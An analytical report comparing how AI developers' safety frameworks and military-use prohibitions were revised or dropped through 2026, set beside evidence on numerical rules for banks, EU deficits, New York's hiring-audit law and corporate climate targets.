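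At the end of the month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies must now slow down enough to proceed safely. He describes the company's steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October version of the Roadmap includes a plan for a policy on the speed of research.

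Anthropic withheld models from general release nine months after it removed its promise to pause. This is evidence against the idea that the company removed the promise because it had stopped caring about the danger. But under the old policy, a pause would end once safeguards were adequate, so the public knew the condition at least roughly. Anthropic can end the current pause whenever its leaders think best, without breaking or rewriting its policy.

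### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often.

| Version | Main change | Coding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | First version | Baseline | |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Judges whether safeguards are sufficient, instead of rating the model again with safeguards in place | Unclear | More realistic tests, vaguer standard |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Competitor clause | Weaker | Requirements can fall if a rival behaves badly |
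| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed | Weaker | A danger loses its threshold |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Rewrite announced | Not coded | Depends on the new text |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | First version | Baseline | |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Recommends a security level for each threshold | Stronger | Links particular protections to particular dangers |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Adoption may depend on other developers | Weaker | Gives Google a reason not to act alone |
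| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Adds a threshold for manipulation and extends safety reviews to large internal deployments | Stronger | Covers another danger and models not on sale |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Adds Tracked Capability Levels | Stronger | More levels for Google to monitor |

Under its first framework, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas, both before and after adding safeguards. It could deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was high or below. In 2025 the company dropped the two lower levels and the rating with safeguards. It now rates what a model can do without safeguards, then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

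Under the old framework, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests might have earned a medium rating after mitigation even though a determined attacker could undo the training. OpenAI now avoids this mistake by testing a version that rarely refuses. But the old framework described what medium meant, so outsiders knew roughly how much risk OpenAI would allow to remain, which they can't tell from the word "sufficiently".

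OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026 and released it two days later. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI only had to find that its safeguards were good enough. The 2023 rule would have required it to argue that the safeguards had brought Astra down two levels, to medium. OpenAI might have been able to make that argument, but it would have had to make it against a published description of that level. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also redefined the levels.

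Google DeepMind's revisions, by contrast, have mostly strengthened its framework. The first version didn't specify which protections went with which threshold, and the second largely did, at least for security. Later versions extended the list of dangers and the kinds of use that Google reviews. But a framework that starts with so many gaps is easier to strengthen, and a new threshold requires little of the company until a model approaches it. The Tracked Capability Levels make it less likely that a dangerous ability will surprise the company, but how much they constrain it will depend on what Google does when a model reaches one.

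### Learning or dilution?

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and few people would want developers to keep rules written for the chatbots of 2023. Karnofsky goes further, arguing that such a new kind of policy should change dramatically and that people shouldn't treat loosening a commitment as bad in itself. A less charitable reading is that companies keep a promise while it is easy and rewrite it when it is about to require a sacrifice.

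A company may revise its rules often because it is learning or because it is diluting its promises, but the timing and direction of the changes would differ. A company that is learning would change its rules whenever it found a mistake, and would sometimes find that a burdensome requirement was still too lax. One that is diluting its promises would change the burdensome ones shortly before it had to keep them, and would nearly always loosen them.

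Some of Anthropic's revisions look like learning. No launch was at stake when it gave its trustees power over outside reviews, and the April 2026 wording on expected progress let it declare a threshold met earlier than it otherwise could have. The revisions that affect whether it must delay a model look more like dilution. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first had to meet the standard. It removed its promise to pause at a time when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and it raised the AI-research threshold when progress was close to reaching it. No revision since March 2025 has made Anthropic more likely to have to hold back a finished model.

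The timing of the revisions is not conclusive, because people also examine a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, and may only then notice flaws that had been there for years. But learning from experience does not easily explain why the mistakes Anthropic found in its most burdensome requirements nearly always made them too strict.

Karnofsky would probably not find this embarrassing. He wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of harm to the business, so he would treat the discovery that a promise does too much harm as a lesson like any other. On this view, a company that revises a promise when it starts to hurt the business can be learning and diluting its commitment at the same time. People who wanted the promise because it would hold even then will not accept that lesson as a reason to drop it.

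### Do published changes cost more?

Anthropic has published redlines, which mark every difference from the previous version, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Its list of versions shows none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which contained most of the important changes. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would have been nearly unreadable, and a plain list of what Anthropic had removed would have been more useful. The changelog lists 11 changes for version 2.0, but for version 3.0 it only refers readers to the announcement, which does not contain the word "pause". Readers had to learn from Karnofsky's personal post, published the same day, that the biggest change was the end of the implied commitment to pause.

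A company's description of its edits is a poor substitute for a line-by-line comparison of the texts. Anthropic said on its website that neither of the main edits in version 3.1 significantly changed the substance of the policy, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the AI-research threshold. In the changelog for version 3.4, it explained the new comparison with earlier progress but did not mention the switch from "could" to "seems likely", which a line-by-line comparison would easily reveal.

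Publication has had some effect. Readers' comments led Anthropic to clarify version 3.0 within six weeks, partly by stating more plainly that it remained free to pause. The August risk report also covers changes to the policy since the previous report, including both revised thresholds, which makes it difficult for Anthropic to change a threshold unnoticed.

But none of this has made it much harder for companies to weaken their commitments. Anthropic published a redline showing how it had narrowed its security standard, and the narrower standard took effect as planned. The rewrite of February 2026 was the most conspicuous revision any developer has made. It took Anthropic a year of internal work and lost it some people's trust, but the board could still approve it without anyone else's agreement.

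## Have ethical pledges without numbers held better or worse?

A board can rewrite any voluntary promise whenever it likes, including a threshold. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to keep their AI out of certain military or surveillance work. These prohibitions involve no test or threshold, so a company that wants to escape one has to break, reinterpret or delete it.

### Google's ban on weapons and surveillance

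Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018, after months of protest over Project Maven, which used its AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees had signed a petition and dozens had resigned.

After seven general values, Google listed four kinds of technology that it would not design or deploy:

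- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Only the ban on weapons was close to categorical. Google could still pursue a risky project under the first item if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and the last two depended on norms that governments dispute. Even the weapons ban was open to interpretation. According to Fortune (2026), Maven's analysis was used in selecting targets, but Google could have argued that the principal purpose of software that interprets drone footage is intelligence, not injury. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search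 and rescue.

Google removed all four prohibitions on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. It announced its new principles near the end of a post about its annual report on responsible AI. Google's *Responsible AI* cites global competition for AI leadership and says democracies should work together to support national security, but does not mention that the company had dropped the prohibitions. Gizmodo noticed that Google did add a note to the 2018 post saying it had updated its principles.

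Journalists found the deletion almost immediately. *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Zeff, 2025) credits Bloomberg with spotting it first. Bloomberg's article, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), relied on screenshots of the old page. When its reporters asked Google for comment, a spokesperson sent them the blog post. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) established that the list was still online on 30 January.

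Google has replaced its prohibitions with ethics principles. It now promises due diligence to align its work with, among other things, widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls this reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

In the same post, Google announced the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework's thresholds did not replace the ban, because they place no limit on selling a model to an army.

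By early May 2026, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes reported terms that include limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Google cannot veto how the government uses the models, and it must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

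The 2018 text might not have prevented this deal, since a general-purpose model's principal purpose is not to serve as a weapon. Google has also kept part of the old distinction in practice. The Next Web reports that the company left a drone-swarm programme and now separates providing tools from building weapons. But after the deletion, staff who opposed the deal could no longer cite a published promise against it. About 600 of them signed a letter of protest, and this time, Fortune notes, Google's leaders did not back down.

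Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned over its military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, another former employee, says that Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". That claim is hard to reconcile with the deleted list, though Hassabis may have meant the values behind it.

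### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page and dropped "military and warfare". It kept a rule against using its services to harm people, such as by developing or using weapons.

OpenAI did not announce that it had deleted its ban on military use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the change two days later. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and described "Don't harm others" as "broad yet easily grasped". He declined to say whether the new rule covered all military use.

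Felix also said that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Verdict that it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use covered such projects. This is a fair point about borderline cases, since tools that protect open-source software mostly benefit civilians. But OpenAI could have written an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead it removed the word "military", which also opened the way to logistics, intelligence analysis and much other military work that doesn't involve weapons.

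The old ban may not have constrained much either. In 2023, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Just after the change, The Intercept looked at customised versions of ChatGPT and found signs that American military personnel were already using them for paperwork.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close relationships between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

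Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute as the appeals court described it. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the wording, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

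On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Military contractors cannot use Claude for Pentagon work either. The Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026), and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would soon follow.

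The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "illegal and baseless" and an act of unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the department considered authorised.

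On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely.

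### Why keep one promise and drop the other?

Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its scaling policy in the same week that it refused Hegseth's demand. The company's argument against pausing while others continued could also have justified accepting the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI and xAI signed deals in March, so the military still got AI, from companies that had agreed to fewer restrictions.

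One explanation is that the two promises had different purposes. A pause is meant to reduce the total risk from AI, and it may fail if rivals ignore it. A refusal to help with mass surveillance is meant to keep the company itself from taking part. It achieves that even if a rival takes the contract, so it doesn't need a competitor clause.

The consequences also differed. Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers if it had paused for long. When it refused the Pentagon, it lost a large customer and faced a long legal fight, but it could still train its best models and sell them to nearly everyone else. However, Anthropic could not have known in February how far the government would go.

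Who wanted the change probably mattered too. Anthropic revised its scaling policy on its own initiative and could present the result as an improvement. Hegseth made a demand with a deadline, so giving in would have looked like surrender. Anthropic could also keep the promise Hegseth wanted changed just by refusing new contract terms, whereas keeping its promise to pause could have required it to hold back a finished model.

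Finally, Anthropic had already relaxed its other restrictions on national security work. The two remaining bans were presumably the ones its leaders cared about most, and a company is more likely to defend a promise after it has dropped the inconvenient parts.

None of these explanations depends on the absence of a number. The bans were clear, which may have helped, because Anthropic could hardly accept "all lawful uses" and claim that nothing had changed. But Google's later deal suggests that a compromise was possible, since a company can state limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in the contract while giving up the power to enforce them. Anthropic could perhaps have accepted similar terms and told the public that its principles were intact.

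### Quantified and clear-cut are different things

A commitment is quantified if it contains a number. It is clear-cut if people who know the facts would agree on whether the company has kept it. Advocates of thresholds often ask for quantified commitments in the hope of getting clear-cut ones, but a commitment can have either property without the other.

| | Clear-cut | Open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
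| Number | Speed limit of 70 miles per hour | Anthropic's threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress |
| No number | OpenAI's former ban on "military and warfare" uses | Google's promise to avoid unfair bias |

Anthropic's threshold specifies an exact factor of two, but people who know the facts can still disagree about whether progress has doubled. OpenAI's ban contained no figure, but anyone could tell without a test that it prohibited planning an air strike.

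Prohibitions are usually clear only in typical cases. It was unclear whether OpenAI's ban applied when the customer was a military agency and the product was a tool for protecting civilian software. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance depends on an unstated number, because somebody has to decide how many people's data a programme must collect before it counts as "mass". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a statement about the deal in which Google opposed autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". A weapon that selects ten targets a minute for an officer to approve might or might not meet that standard. A number, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target, could make the prohibition clearer.

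Even a clear promise is of little use if nobody can check whether it is being kept. Google's employees warned that on classified networks the military could use AI in harmful ways "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". A numerical limit would not solve that problem, but a capability threshold has some advantage because a developer can test its own model.

### Did companies keep their more specific promises?

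A study of AI companies' promises to the White House allows a comparison of specific and vague wording across the same companies. Fifteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the team discussed any disagreements.

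OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The table gives the average for each commitment. Its last column is a rough judgement of the wording and is not part of the study.

| Commitment | Average score | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Fairly specific |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | Fairly specific |
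| Research on risks to society | 55% | Very vague |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Mixed |
| Red-teaming (trying to make models misbehave) | 35% | Mixed |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | Vague |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Specific |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Fairly specific |

(Wang and colleagues give both figures for protecting weights. The difference corresponds to whether Palantir gets full marks or none.)

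Specific commitments are among both the highest and the lowest scores in the table, so specificity alone does not predict the scores. The highest score is inflated by companies that passed because they did not make audio or images. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

The vague commitments may have scored too well. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also acted against the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partnered with the charity Thorn, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. It is harder to get credit for a specific commitment, such as running a reward programme, without fulfilling it. The score for protecting weights may also be low because companies with good security have sensible reasons not to describe it.

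A company's interests seem to explain how well a pledge holds better than its wording does. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only five reported safety evaluations, even though both indicators belong to the same commitment and are about equally specific. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, which recalls how little authority ethics staff had over launches.

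The first companies to sign averaged 69%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies got credit for things they would have done anyway. The study does not record what the companies did before signing, so it cannot show how much the promises changed their behavior.

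Wang and colleagues still recommend precise commitments that state what evidence would be enough. Their scoring supports this. The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores, largely because the commitments were ambiguous and companies published different amounts of detail. Unlike the researchers, a company judging itself may have a product to launch, and it would have at least as much room to interpret the commitments in its own favour. But the commitments contained no numerical targets, so the study cannot show whether adding numbers would have helped.

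### How the cases compare

The table sets the three prohibitions beside the two threshold commitments that came under the most pressure.

| Commitment | How long it lasted | How outsiders learned of a change | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on weapons and some surveillance | 6 years 8 months | Journalists compared versions of the page | Some military contracts |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | In force in 2023, deleted in January 2024 | A journalist found it within two days | Defence work, including some with DARPA |
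| Anthropic's limits on military use | Still in dispute in November 2026 | No known change since the refusal | Pentagon business and a legal fight |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | 2 years 5 months | New policy, explained in an employee's post | Possibly years of delay |
| OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level | 16 months before a model was near the level | Outsiders had to compare the promise with OpenAI's later statements | A halt in developing its best model |

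Google's prohibitions lasted longest, but how long a pledge lasts is a poor measure of its strength. Google became wary of defence work after the Maven protests, so for some years the prohibitions may have prevented little that it wanted to do. It deleted them 14 or 15 months before agreeing to the classified deal. OpenAI deleted its ban when it wanted more freedom to work with the military. Both companies changed the text before it could obstruct them, much as Anthropic did with some of its safety requirements.

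Prohibitions have a clearer advantage in that their removal is easier to notice. Neither Google nor OpenAI announced what it had deleted, yet reporters found out within days and could explain it in a headline. Few newspapers would run a story about a company changing "could" to "seems likely" in the definition of a threshold. A company can also dilute a threshold without changing its text, by choosing easier tests. But press coverage did not persuade either Google or OpenAI to restore its ban.

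Anthropic kept a prohibition at considerable expense, while OpenAI and Google gave up theirs when keeping them would have meant losing business. Wording does not easily explain the difference, since OpenAI's ban was at least as clear as Anthropic's. Differences between the companies' leaders, or in how publicly the government applied pressure, may explain more.

Five cases from three companies are not enough to show which kind of promise is stronger. The prohibitions all concern military or surveillance work, where a single government can be both customer and regulator, while the threshold commitments concern dangers that mostly have not yet arisen. News coverage also skews the selection, because it rarely includes companies that quietly turn down contracts to keep their promises. Without access to the companies' customer records, nobody can tell how often they ignored their prohibitions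 while those were still published.

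## How have numerical limits fared outside AI safety?

Banks, governments and employers have been subject to numerical rules for much longer than AI companies, and researchers have often been able to study their records. Most of those bound by the rules found a way to soften them, and how they did so depended on who measured the result, who could punish a breach and who could change the rule.

### New York City's hiring law

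Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to publish figures on bias in the software they use to screen job applicants. Each year an independent auditor must calculate "impact ratios" for the software. A group's ratio is the rate at which its members advance, divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

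For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for these audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the software. Some employers had no openings in the city at the time, but of the 267 that did, only 14 had posted an audit.

These low figures do not show that employers broke the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, such as a person's judgement. Employers decide whether they meet this description, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. Wright and colleagues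 call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but avoided it for jobs in New York because of the law.

Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a related study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Those clients may have had a sound legal reason, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

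Gerchick and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and showed that missing data could also hide low ratios. Suppose that in their example another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and 10 of them advanced. The auditor would still report a ratio of 0.8 for women, although the true ratio would be 0.67 if all 50 were women and 1 if all 50 were men.

The city has done little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the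 agency. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Enforcement may still improve, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the agency now has more money and staff, and that its new commissioner is interested in algorithmic decisions.

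New York's law is a poor test of whether numerical limits work, because it requires a number but sets no limit. It is a better test of letting the regulated party decide whether a rule applies, which AI companies also do. If a company releases a model without a particular safeguard, outsiders may not know whether it broke its promise or determined that the model was below the threshold. This is somewhat easier to judge for the largest AI developers, which usually publish reasons for their determinations, than for New York's employers, who do not have to explain why they consider themselves exempt.

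### Banks that estimate their own risk

The closest parallel to an AI company running its own evaluations is a bank using its own models to calculate how much capital it needs. Capital is funding from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money. Regulators require a minimum amount, but banks generally prefer to hold less because capital is an expensive way to fund loans.

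Under international rules that Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A higher estimate meant the bank needed more capital for the loan. Supervisors had to approve the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether banks were honest when they estimated a borrower's chance of default. Banks moved their loans one portfolio at a time to a new system in which these estimates affected capital requirements. For several years, therefore, two banks could lend to the same firm while only one had a capital requirement that depended on its estimate. The two banks' estimates should have been about the same on average, but for the same firm in the same year, they were 22% to 29% lower where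 capital depended on them. For a typical loan, an estimate that much lower reduced the capital requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%.

The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Estimates that did not affect capital showed no such bias.

The banks seem to have known that the loans were risky, because they charged higher interest on them. Their estimates for existing loans hardly changed when those loans moved to the new system, so they did not simply lower their old estimates. The bias was worse for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before, and worse where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. This could have happened without anyone falsifying a figure, and Behn and colleagues compare it to Goodhart's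 law.

The evidence from interest rates suggests a way for outsiders to check AI companies. The rates a bank charged showed what it thought of a borrower when it had money at stake. Similarly, an AI company that tells customers its model can do an expert's work should have to explain why it reaches a more modest conclusion in its safety report.

### Counting the days when a bank was wrong

Banks also estimate how much they could lose from trading in financial markets. The usual measure, "value at risk", is a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators can check the estimate by counting the days on which the bank lost more.

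Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often daily trading losses exceeded banks' own risk estimates at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. If the estimates were accurate, losses would exceed them on 1% of trading days, or about 0.63 times in a 63-day quarter. The average over the whole period was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

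Turbulent markets could explain much of that rise, so Begley and colleagues controlled for conditions that affected every bank in a given quarter and for lasting differences between banks. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its estimates 1.17 more times, on average, in the next quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. Banks therefore seem to have understated their risk most when capital was hardest to raise and regulators most needed accurate figures.

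Regulators do penalise banks for bad estimates. They set the capital requirement for trading at

capital = k × value at risk,

where k is 3 if the bank exceeded its estimate on four or fewer days in the past year, and rises to 4 if it did so on ten or more. Suppose that a bank reports 25% less risk than it has, so it initially holds a quarter less capital than it should. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will exceed the reported figure on about 4% of days, or roughly ten times a year. Regulators will then raise k to 4, and the bank will need 4 × 0.75, or 3, times its true value at risk. An honest bank needs exactly the same amount. The higher multiplier ends the saving, but the bank keeps whatever it gained in the meantime.

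A bank that exceeds its estimate on five or more days also faces closer scrutiny, which seems to deter banks still below five. Banks that had just passed that number exceeded their estimates almost five times as often in the next quarter as those just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank past the line has less to lose from further breaches because it already faces many of the consequences of extra scrutiny. An AI company that has declared a threshold crossed may also have little reason to be careful about how far its next model exceeds it, unless a higher threshold adds requirements.

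AI companies' judgements about capability are harder to check against outcomes than banks' risk estimates. A bank supervisor can compare value at risk with the actual result about 250 times a year. Nobody can do this for a company's judgement that its model would not help a novice build a biological weapon. That judgement could be wrong for years without causing harm, and if harm did reveal the error, it would be too late to prevent it. However, an AI company makes only a few conspicuous determinations, which critics can examine one by one, whereas banks could hide a small bias among thousands of loans.

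Outside enforcers can be lenient. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied how banks responded when the European Banking Authority reviewed their capital in 2011. Banks improved their reported capital substantially by changing accounting adjustments, without a matching increase in shareholders' equity or a reduction in risk. How much they did this varied greatly between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated it in their own banks.

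### Europe's limit on deficits

The countries that adopted the euro agreed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3% of GDP. Governments report the figures under common accounting rules, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks them. The limit is exact and well known, and exceeding it embarrasses politicians.

von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, looked for borrowing that governments had kept out of the deficit. If a government's debt is Bₜ at the end of a year and Bₜ₋₁ at the end of the year before, and its deficit is Dₜ, the unexplained part of the increase is

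Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁ − Dₜ.

Economists call the difference between the change in a government's debt and its reported deficit the stock-flow adjustment. For example, if a government starts a year with debts of €1,000 billion, reports a deficit of €30 billion and ends the year owing €1,045 billion, the adjustment is €15 billion. The difference can have innocent causes, such as changes in exchange rates or the purchase of financial assets. But a government can also borrow money, give it to a loss-making public company and record the payment as an investment, which raises its debt without raising its reported deficit.

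Innocent adjustments should have little to do with the size of the deficit. In the 15 countries that von Hagen and Wolff studied, the correlation between the two was −0.03 from 1980 to 1997. From 1998 to 2003, when the deficit rules were in force, it was −0.53, meaning that governments with lower reported deficits tended to have larger adjustments. The relationship was strongest for the part of the deficit that recessions cause, and recessions are when cutting spending or raising taxes is most painful. Like the banks, governments appear to have used their discretion most when honest compliance would have been hardest.

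The limit probably still had some effect. Von Hagen and Wolff found that, leaving the adjustments aside, government debt grew by about 4.5% of GDP a year before the rules applied and by almost three percentage points less afterward. They credit the rules, although a stronger economy in the late 1990s may have helped. Creative accounting seems to have offset only part of the improvement.

A dispute in Germany shows that a single decision about classification could determine whether a country complied with the deficit limit, which is why it matters who makes that decision. In 1995 the federal government took over the debts of the Treuhandanstalt, the agency that had held East Germany's state companies. The debts came to 204 billion marks, or more than 6% of GDP. Germany's statistical office wanted to count them as part of the deficit, which would have put it far above the 3% limit. The finance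 minister, Theo Waigel, objected, and Eurostat accepted his view. He may have been right, since the government had not spent all that money in one year.

Europe's rules also limited total debt to 60% of GDP, and the debt figure included borrowing that governments kept out of the deficit. But breaching the debt limit did little harm to a government's reputation, so publishing the debt figure as well was not much of a safeguard.

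The governments bound by the EU's deficit rules also decide on the penalties, through their finance ministers. In November 2003 the ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany, and in 2005 governments loosened the rules. They kept the 3% limit, which is in a protocol to the EU treaties that they can replace only unanimously. It was much easier to change how quickly a country had to correct its deficit and what excuses it could offer. AI companies could similarly keep a threshold's wording but require less when a model crosses it. The EU has since revised its rules again, and the spending path each government must follow now depends partly on forecasts of stock-flow adjustments, which are changes in debt that the deficit doesn't explain.

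### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies that set climate targets have even more freedom, because they choose the number, report their own emissions and can abandon the target. In this respect they are much like AI companies with voluntary frameworks. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 1,041 companies whose emissions reduction targets ended in 2020, using the companies' own reports to CDP, an organisation that collects climate data.

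| Outcome by 2021 | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped reporting on it without disclosing the outcome | 320 | 31% |

Most companies met their targets, but the study can't show how many would have reduced their emissions anyway. Other targets disappeared, and Jiang and colleagues calculated that companies would have missed 63% of those set as an absolute amount of emissions. Some companies replaced a target with a more ambitious one for a later year. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), for example, Finland's national airline no longer mentioned its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year came, and had instead promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. A new target may be better for the climate, but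 it also postpones the date on which anyone can say the company has failed.

The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, because only 15% of them happened in 2020. Companies suffered little for missing a target. The media covered just three of the 88 failures, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of news coverage. But announcing a target had improved companies' ratings and coverage.

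All three companies whose failures made the news had admitted them in their own reports. Two of them, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, then faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Three cases are weak evidence, but a company that expects criticism only if it admits a failure has a reason to keep quiet. AI companies have the same incentive when they discover a lapse that no outsider could have noticed, such as the one with Anthropic's biological classifiers.

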